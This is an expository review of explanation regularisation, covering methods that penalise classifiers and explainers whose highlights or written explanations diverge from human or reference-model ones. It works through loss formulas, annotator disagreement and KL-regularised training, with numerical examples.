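# Constraining learned explanations to resemble human explanations: regularisation methods and their effects on accuracy

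## Background: learned explanations, human explanations and how they are scored

Explanation regularisation trains a machine-learning model to produce both correct outputs and explanations of those outputs that resemble the ones people give. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a master's thesis, describes it as optimising jointly for correct predictions and good explanations. In practice, the training procedure adds to the model's error a penalty that grows as the model's explanation departs from a human one. Without this penalty, nothing in training favours explanations that people can follow, and a model can learn wordings or scoring patterns that serve the task but mean little to a reader.

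### Three kinds of explanation

When a sentiment classifier labels a film review "negative", an attribution map can help explain the output by scoring how much each word influenced it. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, a framework for testing explanation penalties on text classifiers, compute these scores from gradients (how far the output would shift if the numbers representing a word shifted slightly), from attention weights (the proportions in which a transformer network mixes information from different words) or with a separate extractor trained for the purpose. Marking only the highest-scoring words turns the map into a highlight.

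A highlight can only mark words that are already in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) illustrate this limit in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, with a pair of sentences labelled "contradiction". In the first, a race dog runs on a track; in the second, the dog runs around his yard. A highlight could mark "track" and "yard", but the written explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", gives a fact that appears in neither sentence. Wiegreffe and Marasović call free text more expressive than highlights and generally more readable.

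Whether a written explanation affects a model's decision can depend on where in the system it is produced. If the model chooses a label and then writes a justification, the text may have had no part in the decision. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020) describes a system in which the text comes first. A generator reads a question and writes a few words, and a classifier uses those words to choose among the answers.

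The remaining kind of explanation describes a model's internal state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines activations as the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text while processing it. An activation explainer takes one such list and writes a description of it. The description doesn't justify a decision, and it can't be checked against a known correct answer because nobody knows beforehand what a given activation encodes. Natural language autoencoders instead score each description by how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from it.

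### Where the human explanations come from

Most human highlights come from people marking one example at a time. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words in a film review that recommended seeing or avoiding the film. One sample highlight was "the romance was enchanting". Under the guidelines, annotators did not have to mark everything and could skim the plot summary. Two paid students working under the same conditions marked averages of 5 and 10 passages per review, and the highlights of the student who marked fewer overlapped with only 42% of the other's. So a word is quite often unmarked only because the annotator did not bother to mark it. Treating every unmarked word as irrelevant will therefore penalise a model for using good evidence.

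Other datasets show more agreement, though none comes close to unanimity. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that pools seven collections of human highlights, reports Cohen's kappa values from 0.62 to 0.85 for six of the seven. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after discounting chance, and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly.

Word lists take less work to produce than annotations of individual examples. One list serves the whole task. It can contain the important words, which then count as important wherever they appear while all others count as unimportant, or it can contain the words to ignore. Joshi and colleagues note that such references fit individual examples less closely but may carry a more general signal. For example, a sentiment list containing "enchanting" would mark the word as important both in a rave review and in a complaint that the film is "anything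 but enchanting".

The best-known source of written explanations is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset collected from 6,325 crowdworkers. It covers some 570,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of them. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second says the adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and almost 20% for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, because workers tended to give one reason where several were needed. A model that matched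 the human explanations exactly would repeat these errors.

Sometimes there is no human text to match, so researchers use a language model instead. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a frozen, pre-trained text generator as its reference model and requires the explainer to stay close to that model's way of writing. To train an explainer of activations, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets and trained the explainer on these before the main training.

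Text of this sort imitates human explanations but was not written by people. The summaries were short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed the same style in the explainer's output after all later training. Claude summarised the text up to the point from which the researchers took the activation, so each summary was only a reasonable guess at what the activation concerns, not a description of the activation itself.

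### The training objective

All these methods share one objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{expl}}$$

The task loss, $L_{\text{task}}$, measures how badly the model performs its task. For a classifier it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so confident mistakes give the largest loss. For a natural language autoencoder it is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The explanation penalty, $L_{\text{expl}}$, grows with the gap between the model's explanation and the reference. It may be an error between two sets of scores, a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) or a loss built on an overlap measure, which counts shared content. The penalty weight, written λ for highlights and by convention β for written explanations,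 sets how much the gap counts. When the weight is zero, the model trains on the task loss alone.

Suppose a hypothetical model A has a task loss of 0.30 and an explanation penalty of 0.50, while model B has 0.40 and 0.10. Model A has the lower total loss when the penalty's weight, λ, is below 0.25. Above that, model B does, because its explanations are closer to human ones, even though it is worse at the task.

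Weights from different experiments cannot be compared directly because the penalties are in different units. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used λ = 1000 in most experiments, simply to bring the two terms to a similar size. Camburu and colleagues split a total weight of 1 between label and explanation and gave the label 0.6, which is equivalent to λ = 0.67.

The human reference is available only during training. Whether it has a useful effect afterwards depends on a premise stated by Ross and colleagues, that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. The condition of faithfulness matters because, as Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) point out in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, a model can lower the penalty by producing a human-looking map while still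 relying on other words.

The objective predates its use with neural networks. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, to be less confident of a review's label when a highlighted passage was deleted. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zaidan and Eisner's *Modeling Annotators* (2008) added a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. In 2017 Ross and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by penalising sensitivity to parts of the input marked as irrelevant. e-SNLI provided written explanations at scale in 2018, and by 2020 Latcinnik and Berant were training a generator to write explanations without human examples. To keep the generated text meaningful, they penalised repetition and divergence from the original language model, and added a simple classifier that had to answer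 from the generated words alone.

### Accuracy, fidelity, plausibility and readability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data that differ from it, such as reviews from another website.

The other three quantities describe the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate them. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used or represented. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. For highlights, researchers usually measure plausibility as overlap with what people marked. Readability is how easily a person can understand the explanation as language.

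A classifier may learn to judge reviews by the film's title if every review of one film in its training data was negative. Suppose it labels a new review of that film "negative" and highlights "dreadful", the same word a human annotator highlighted. Plausibility, measured by token F1, is then 1, the maximum. Token F1 combines the share of the model's marked words that the person also marked with the share of the person's words that the model marked. Fidelity is close to zero, because the classifier relied on the title. The explanation is readable and the label is correct, but the classifier would also label a favourable review of the same film negative. If it had highlighted the title instead, fidelity would have been high, but annotators would have found the explanation implausible.

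DeYoung and colleagues propose tests of whether a classifier's prediction depends on the highlighted words. Their comprehensiveness score is the probability of the predicted label on the full text minus its probability after the highlighted words are deleted. If deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.96, the score is 0.01; if deleting the title lowers it to 0.55, the score is 0.42. Their sufficiency score measures whether the highlighted words alone support the same prediction. Deletion tests assume that words contribute independently to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a working assumption of the field but do not endorse it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would prefer to measure faithfulness by degree.

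Even plausibility is hard to score for written explanations. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which counts word sequences that two texts share. Human explanations scored only 22.51 against one another, and the model's scored 22.40. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for 80 correctly predicted labels, they judged only 34.68% correct. They considered BLEU unreliable for the task and stopped using it.

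Jacovi and Goldberg argue persuasively that people cannot judge fidelity directly, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct examples of fidelity to train on. A human highlight records why the label is right, whereas a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what went wrong. Any penalty for departing from human explanations therefore targets plausibility or readability, and can improve fidelity only indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

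*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) finds a positive correlation between plausibility and fidelity across language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging plausibility, but warns that the sample is small. The comparison is between different models, and larger models tended to write better explanations overall. It therefore gives little reason to expect that using a penalty to raise plausibility in a single model will also raise fidelity.

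### Two reasons for the constraint

Some researchers add the penalty to get a better classifier. Training data often permit several rules that fit equally well, and the labels don't show which rule a person would use. Ross and colleagues built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits by placing a small grey square in a corner of each. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without the squares. Penalising the network's sensitivity to the squares solved the problem. This only required specifying that the corners were irrelevant, without describing what a good explanation of a digit looks like.

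Other researchers want explanations they can read. Latcinnik and Berant state that better performance is not their goal. They worry that training the generator and classifier together can change how the two models use words, so that the classifier still picks the right answer from text that no longer means what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note the same problem in their own method, because the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation's content.

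These aims can call for different penalties. A penalty meant to improve generalisation has to act on the evidence the model uses, so it compares an attribution map with a human highlight or forbids known shortcuts. A penalty meant to keep text readable only has to keep the explainer's writing close to a reference model's, which requires no human explanation of the example at hand. The fluent sentence "the acting is dreadful" would satisfy a readability penalty, but the classifier that judges by title would still rely on the title alone. A penalty on sensitivity to the title could fix that classifier without producing any text. The expected effect on accuracy also differs. Ross and colleagues wanted the constraint to raise accuracy on shifted data, whereas Latcinnik and Berant accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for better text.

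## The mathematics of penalties on highlighted words

The explanation penalty compares two lists of numbers, the model's attribution map and the human highlight, and its formula determines which differences between them raise the loss. Different formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even on a five-word sentence.

Take "the film was truly dreadful", labelled "negative", in which a human annotator marks the last two words. The binary highlight is $h = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. Dividing it by the number of marked words, $k = 2$, gives the normalised target $t = (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which sums to 1 as attention weights do. Two hypothetical models assign these scores:

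$$s^A = (0.06,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.04,\ 0.80), \qquad s^B = (0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.35,\ 0.35)$$

Model A puts 0.84 of its weight on the marked words, nearly all of it on "dreadful". Model B puts less weight, 0.70, but spreads it evenly across the marked words.

### Errors between scores

The simplest penalties measure the gap at each word and average over the $n$ words. Mean squared error (MSE) squares the gaps, and mean absolute error (MAE) ignores their sign:

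$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - t_i)^2, \qquad L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - t_i|$$

Squaring penalises one large gap more heavily than several small ones with the same total. Model A falls 0.46 short on "truly", and this gap accounts for more than two thirds of its squared error but exactly half of its absolute error. Against the normalised target, model B has the lower penalty on both measures, with an MSE of 0.015 compared with model A's 0.062, and an MAE of 0.12 compared with 0.184.

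Measured against the binary highlight, MAE reverses the ranking of the models, at 0.264 for A and 0.32 for B. If the scores sum to 1 and $m$ is the total weight on marked words, this MAE equals $(1 + k - 2m)/n$. For a given highlight, it depends only on $m$, not on how the model divides that weight among the marked words.

Huber loss combines squared and absolute error. It equals half the squared error when the gap between score and target is at most a threshold, δ, and grows linearly with the gap beyond that. Joshi and colleagues tested it with δ = 1, the default in their software. But when scores and targets both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so the linear part never applies and the penalty is half the MSE. Any difference between their Huber and MSE results must then come from the halved penalty weight or from chance variation between training runs.

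Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each word as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[h_i \log s_i + (1 - h_i)\log(1 - s_i)\big]$$

The logarithm heavily penalises low scores on marked words. "Truly", with its score of 0.04, accounts for almost nine tenths of model A's penalty of 0.72. Model B's penalty is 0.48. The formula that Joshi and colleagues print has only the first term, which covers marked words. This term is enough when the scores must sum to 1, because raising the scores of marked words lowers the rest. But if each word has its own independent score, a model can reduce the one-term penalty to zero by scoring every word 1.

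### KL divergence from human to model

KL divergence compares two distributions, so both lists must sum to 1. In the direction that most researchers use for highlights, the human target comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_i t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

Unmarked words have $t_i = 0$, so they contribute nothing directly. Weight on them affects the result only by leaving less weight for the marked words. With natural logarithms, the result is about 1.03 nats for model A and 0.36 nats for model B.

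The sum splits into $-\log m$, which penalises weight outside the highlight, and a term that measures how unevenly the model divides its remaining weight among the marked words. These terms are 0.17 and 0.85 for model A, and 0.36 and 0 for model B. Model A therefore keeps more of its weight inside the highlight, and its total penalty is higher only because it gives "dreadful" more weight than "truly".

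The gradient shows what training does about this. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores $z_i$ of any size into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Substituting this into the divergence, and using the fact that the target sums to 1, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s) = \sum_i t_i \log t_i - \sum_i t_i z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term does not contain $z$. Differentiating the other two leaves

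$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s)}{\partial z_i} = s_i - t_i$$

which is the model's weight minus the target. Training moves each raw score against its gradient. For model A the gradient is (0.06, 0.05, 0.05, −0.46, 0.30), so the raw score of "truly" goes up and that of "dreadful" goes down. A single step of size 1 cuts the weight on "dreadful" from 0.80 to 0.73 and raises "truly" from 0.04 to 0.08. The penalty drops from 1.03 to 0.73, even though the unmarked words' combined weight has risen from 0.16 to 0.19.

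A binary highlight on "truly dreadful" records only that both words matter. Dividing by two gives each word a target weight of one half, and the KL penalty then pushes the model towards that equal split. The annotator gave no reason to take weight off "dreadful". "The film was dreadful" is still plainly negative, whereas "truly" would fit just as well before "wonderful".

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) and *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) both use this direction and divide the target equally among the marked words. When the label marks no words, the sentiment paper spreads the target over every word, which trains the model to favour none of them. The bias paper gives unmarked words a target of exactly zero and uses a penalty weight of 4, chosen by tuning.

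Joshi and colleagues treat KL and BCE as separate penalties, but the two formulas they print are identical when the highlight is binary, because $h_i \log h_i$ is zero whether or not a word is marked. With a normalised target, the formulas differ only by a constant, which does not affect the gradient. The different accuracies they report must therefore come from details outside the printed formulas or from variation between runs.

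### KL divergence from model to human

Reversing the arguments changes the penalty completely:

$$\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t) = \sum_i s_i \log \frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Each unmarked word now puts a zero in the denominator. A softmax always gives such words some weight, so the divergence is infinite for model A, model B and any other model that uses a softmax. Training therefore cannot use it to favour one model over another.

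Smoothing fixes the formula by giving each unmarked word a small share, ε, and reducing the marked words' shares to match. With ε = 0.01, the target becomes (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.485, 0.485) and the divergence is 0.57 for model A and 0.46 for model B. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.91 for A and 1.13 for B. The ranking reverses because each unit of weight on an unmarked word adds roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to the divergence, and model B has nearly twice as much weight on unmarked words. The ranking switches at about ε = 0.005, so the choice of this small constant can determine which model has the lower penalty.

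Model-to-human KL also gives little penalty for omissions. It weights each word's log-ratio by the model's own score, so a marked word with a low model score contributes little to the sum. For model A, "truly" adds 1.26 to the penalty in the human-to-model direction but subtracts 0.10 in the reverse direction, with ε = 0.01. Human-to-model KL therefore mainly penalises a model for missing marked words, while model-to-human KL mainly penalises it for giving weight to unmarked ones.

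*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gives unmarked words a very small constant even though its penalty runs from human to model. The constant is mathematically unnecessary in that direction, but it keeps a program from evaluating the logarithm of zero. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, a comparison of hate-speech classifiers, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) train with KL in both directions. Their target is the average of several people's highlights, but a word that nobody marked still has an average of zero, so the reverse formula needs smoothing there too.

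### Order loss

All the penalties so far set a target number for each word or for the marked words together. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, propose a weaker condition, that every marked word should score higher than every unmarked one. Checking each pair separately takes $k(n-k)$ comparisons. It is enough to compare each marked word with the highest-scoring unmarked word:

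$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i:\,h_i = 1} \left(\min\left(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j:\,h_j = 0} s_j} - 1,\ 0\right)\right)^2$$

They use a ratio because attribution scores can differ by orders of magnitude, which would make a penalty on plain differences hard to weight.

Model A's highest-scoring unmarked word is "the", at 0.06. "Truly" scores two thirds of that, and squaring the shortfall of one third gives a penalty of one ninth, or about 0.11. "Dreadful" scores higher than "the" and adds no penalty. In model B, both marked words score higher than every unmarked word, so the penalty is zero. The gradient on model A's raw scores raises "truly" and lowers "the" by equal amounts, and is zero for "dreadful". Order loss thus corrects model A's low score for "truly" without requiring the two marked words to have equal scores.

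However, a model can satisfy it by scoring the highlighted words only slightly higher than the others. For example, the scores (0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.215, 0.215) also give a penalty of zero. Joshi and colleagues suspect that this leaves too weak a signal for learning.

### Hard and soft overlap

Overlap measures compare two sets of words, so they first need a rule for turning scores into a highlight. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) selects as many top-scoring words as the annotator marked. If $\hat{R}$ is the model's set and $R$ the annotator's, intersection over union (IoU) and token F1 are

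$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R} \cup R|}, \qquad \mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R}| + |R|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

Token F1 for a single example is what image researchers call the Dice score. Model A's top two words are "dreadful" and "the", which gives an IoU of 1/3 and an F1 of 1/2. Model B's top two are the two marked words, so it scores 1 on both measures. Because F1 always rises with IoU, the two measures rank any two models the same way on a single example, although their averages over a dataset can produce different rankings.

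Published IoU figures often follow other definitions. DeYoung and colleagues compare unbroken spans of words and count a match only if the IoU exceeds 0.5. "Dreadful" covers exactly half of "truly dreadful", so the IoU is 0.5 and model A would score zero. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* gives partial credit by averaging the best IoU for each span, which would give model A 1/3. Muscato and colleagues print a formula for "IoU-F1" that is algebraically the same as token F1. They report different values for the two, so their figures presumably use the 0.5 threshold mentioned in their text.

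None of these measures works as a training penalty, because small changes in the scores do not affect them. If model A moves 0.01 from "dreadful" to "truly", its top two words stay the same and the IoU remains 1/3. When "truly" overtakes "the", the IoU jumps to 1. The slope is undefined at such jumps and zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023), in *Jaccard Metric Losses*, describe the usual remedy in image segmentation, where a network marks pixels instead of words. It replaces set counts with sums of scores. For the Dice score this gives

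$$\mathrm{Dice}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{2\sum_i s_i h_i}{\sum_i s_i + \sum_i h_i}$$

and the penalty is 1 minus this value. Model A scores 2 × 0.84 / 3 = 0.56 and model B scores 2 × 0.70 / 3 = 0.47. Soft Dice therefore favours model A, whereas hard IoU and KL from human to model both favour model B. Someone who trained with soft Dice and reported IoU could see the training penalty fall while the reported score stood still or got worse.

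The disagreement arises because soft Dice, like MAE against a binary highlight, depends only on the total weight on marked words when the scores sum to 1. Its gradient on a marked word's raw score is proportional to the weight the word already has, so training raises "dreadful" 20 times as strongly as "truly" and widens the gap between them. KL lowers "dreadful" in the same situation. Even a model with all its weight on the two marked words would have a soft Dice score of only 2/3 rather than 1, because its scores sum to 1 and the binary highlight sums to 2.

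*Beyond Accuracy Optimization* (2024), which applies segmentation losses to language-model fine-tuning, warns that Dice loss gives correct predictions more weight than wrong ones and may not penalise errors enough. The paper favours Lovász loss, another smooth substitute for IoU, for tasks in which a model should neither add nor omit words.

The table gives every measure as a penalty, so lower is better.

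| Penalty | Human target | Model A | Model B | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | normalised | 0.062 | 0.015 | B |
| MAE | normalised | 0.184 | 0.120 | B |
| MAE | binary | 0.264 | 0.320 | A |
| Huber, δ = 1 | normalised | 0.031 | 0.008 | B |
| BCE, both terms | binary | 0.72 | 0.48 | B |
| KL, human to model | normalised | 1.03 | 0.36 | B |
| KL, model to human | smoothed, ε = 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.46 | B |
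| KL, model to human | smoothed, ε = 0.001 | 0.91 | 1.13 | A |
| Order loss | binary | 0.11 | 0 | B |
| 1 − soft Dice | binary | 0.44 | 0.53 | A |
| 1 − IoU, top two words | binary | 0.67 | 0 | B |

### How papers scale the scores

Penalties with the same name in two papers can train models towards different targets, because the scores or highlights may be scaled differently. Ferreira and colleagues use mean absolute error (MAE) throughout, but they divide the highlight by the number of marked words when guiding attention and leave it binary when guiding input-times-gradient scores, which multiply each input by its gradient. This is reasonable because gradient scores need not sum to 1, but the MAE values for the two methods are therefore not comparable.

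Huang and colleagues add up the absolute gradients for each word and divide by the sentence total. Joshi and colleagues pass each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Raw scores near zero would all come out close to 0.5, so they first multiply the scores by 100. A raw score of 0.01 then becomes 0.73 instead of 0.502. The scaled sigmoid suits gradient scores, which can be negative. Applied to model A's attention weights, it would put all five words between 0.98 and 1, removing almost all the differences between them.

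Const factors also affect the strength of the penalty. Joshi and colleagues divide KL by the number of words, which makes the penalty on a 500-word review 100 times weaker than on a five-word sentence with the same divergence. Muscato and colleagues do not divide by length, and they use base-2 logarithms, so model A's 1.03 nats becomes 1.48 bits. Changing the base is equivalent to multiplying the penalty weight by 1.44.

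### Noisy highlights

Highlights made from word lists miss some useful words and include some unimportant ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate both errors with a film review that begins "Painful to watch" but goes on to call the performances "accomplished" and "riveting". An expert scored the importance of five words: "painful" 0.1, "but" 0.7, "rewarded" 0.6, "accomplished" 0.6 and "riveting" 0.9. A sentiment list marked only "painful" and "riveting", so it missed "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished" and included "painful", which hardly matters.

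An equal-share target would give "painful" and "riveting" 0.5 each and every other word zero. Huang and colleagues propose order loss as a remedy because it lets unmarked words keep some weight. This only partly solves the problem in their own example, since "painful" would still have to outscore "but", and a model that reproduced the expert's scores exactly would incur an order loss of 0.73. Order loss can handle missing marks as long as every marked word should score higher than all the unmarked ones.

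To handle highlighted words that do not merit a high weight, they add a gate that applies the penalty at random, with a probability equal to the weight outside the highlight. The penalty would apply to model A 16% of the time and to model B 30%. Once a model puts most of its weight on the useful highlighted words, the penalty rarely pushes it to raise the weights of the others. In the film review, however, the two highlighted words hold only about a third of the expert's weight, so the gate would apply the penalty to the expert's scores about two thirds of the time.

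A sentence may also have no highlighted words. The word list that Huang and colleagues used for film reviews marked at least one word in only 56.7% of training sentences, and they applied no explanation penalty to the rest.

Converting written explanations into highlights adds noise. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) highlights every input word that also appears in the e-SNLI explanation, except common function words. An explanation may repeat a word only to make its sentence grammatical, but that word gets the same highlight as the decisive one.

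### Annotators who disagree

When several people annotate the same sentence, their marks have to be combined. Suppose three people annotate the example sentence, and all of them mark "dreadful" but only one marks "truly". A majority vote keeps only "dreadful", while a union keeps both words. Averaging gives the soft highlight (0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1), or (0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75) after normalisation.

KL from human to model depends on the rule. Under the majority vote, it is 0.22 for model A and 1.05 for model B. Under the union, it returns to the original 1.03 for model A and 0.36 for model B. Under the average, model A does slightly better, with 0.41 against 0.49, and the downward push on its raw score for "dreadful" shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. Much of model A's high original KL came from the binary format of the highlight.

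Averaging affects the other formulas in different ways:

- **MSE** has the same gradient against the average highlight as it has when averaged over the annotators one by one. For a word that one person in three marked, both versions lead to a score of 1/3.
- **MAE** does not have this property. Against the average highlight its minimum is at 1/3, but against the three annotators separately it is at 0, which is the majority's answer.
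- **BCE** with both terms has its minimum where the score equals the fraction of annotators who marked the word, although the minimum is no longer zero.
- **Order loss**, as printed, covers only words with a mark of exactly 1 or 0. "Truly", at 1/3, drops out, and model A's penalty falls from 0.11 to zero.
- **Hard IoU and token F1** need a cut-off before anyone can compute them, which discards the disagreement again.

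Soft Dice breaks down. Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, show that for a single item with a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest at a score of 1. It drives fractional targets towards all-or-nothing answers. Their corrected loss is

$$L = 1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i + \sum_i h_i - \sum_i |s_i - h_i|}{\sum_i s_i + \sum_i h_i}$$

The penalty equals the ordinary soft Dice loss when the highlight is binary, and for a fractional highlight it is zero only if the scores match the highlight exactly.

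The tests used medical scans that several experts had outlined. Averaging the outlines, with less weight for experts who differed greatly from the majority, raised the mean Dice score over seven tasks from 76.80% to 79.85%, even though the tests scored against the majority outline. Equal weighting was less reliable, and lowered the score from 58.58% to 52.42% on the brain-tumour task where the experts disagreed most. These results concern images, so they are only suggestive for highlighted words.

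Annotators can disagree just as much about which words to highlight. Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 on an English hate-speech dataset and 0.67 on a Portuguese one. For one English post, three annotators marked nine words between them but agreed on only four. Three of the nine were marked only by an annotator who had labelled the post "offensive", while the other two annotators chose "hate speech". Averaging their highlights mixes reasons for two different labels.

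An average also measures how many people marked a word, which may not reflect how much the word matters. If all three annotators had marked both "truly" and "dreadful", averaging would give the two words equal shares again, and KL would again push model A's weight off "dreadful". Importance scores, like those from Huang and colleagues' expert, avoid this problem, but someone has to score each word by hand.

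## The mathematics of penalties on written explanations

A penalty on highlights compares two scores for the same word. Written explanations cannot be matched word by word, because two people can give the same reason in entirely different words. A common alternative is to compare models instead of individual texts, by penalising the explainer for writing things that a reference model would be unlikely to write.

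Suppose an explainer reads an input and writes an explanation $e$. A reward $r(e)$ measures how useful the explanation is, for example by how well a second model can recover the correct answer from it. Reinforcement learning samples explanations and makes those with high rewards more likely. If the reward is the only objective, the optimal explainer always writes the highest-scoring text, however strange it looks. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse onto the highest-scoring text happens even when the reward captures exactly what people want.

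### The KL penalty, token by token

Write $\pi$ for the explainer and $\pi_0$ for the reference model. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi}[r(e)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

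$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(e_t \mid e_{<t})}{\pi_0(e_t \mid e_{<t})}\right]$$

Suppose the explainer writes a three-token text to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, while the reference model gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Only the first token's probabilities differ, so the log ratio for the whole text is log 5, or 1.61 nats. With β = 0.1, the text needs 0.16 more reward to offset the penalty. Latcinnik and Berant compute the divergence at each step over every token the explainer could have written, which gives the same total on average.

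Because the penalty is a sum, longer texts can accumulate a larger penalty. In *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason a model that explains restaurant recommendations produced outputs as short as "Amazing food".

The direction of the divergence matters as much as it does for highlights. Suppose an explainer writes one bizarre text half of the time and otherwise copies the reference model, and the reference model gives that text a probability of one in a million. The divergence from explainer to reference is 6.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the text becomes less likely under the reference. The divergence from reference to explainer stays at about 0.69 nats, because the explainer still writes everything that the reference would. Zhao and colleagues print their penalty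 in the reference-to-explainer direction, which would do little to stop strange text. But they also call it the commonly used penalty, so they may have swapped the symbols.

### The optimum

The objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(e) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(e)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(e)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_e \pi_0(e)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(e)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this using only the fact that a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Substituting the formula for $p^*$ into the divergence from $\pi$ to $p^*$ gives

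$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi}[r(e)] + \log Z = \log Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

and therefore

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the explainer, so $J$ is highest when the second is zero, which happens only when $\pi = p^*$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Physicists knew this result as the Boltzmann distribution long before language models existed, and Dymetman remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

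For any two explanations $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The explainer still has to choose its tokens one by one, before it knows the reward of the finished text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the rule for this. The probability of each next token is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the value of the partial text so far:

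$$Q(e_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions} \sim \pi_0}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(e)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

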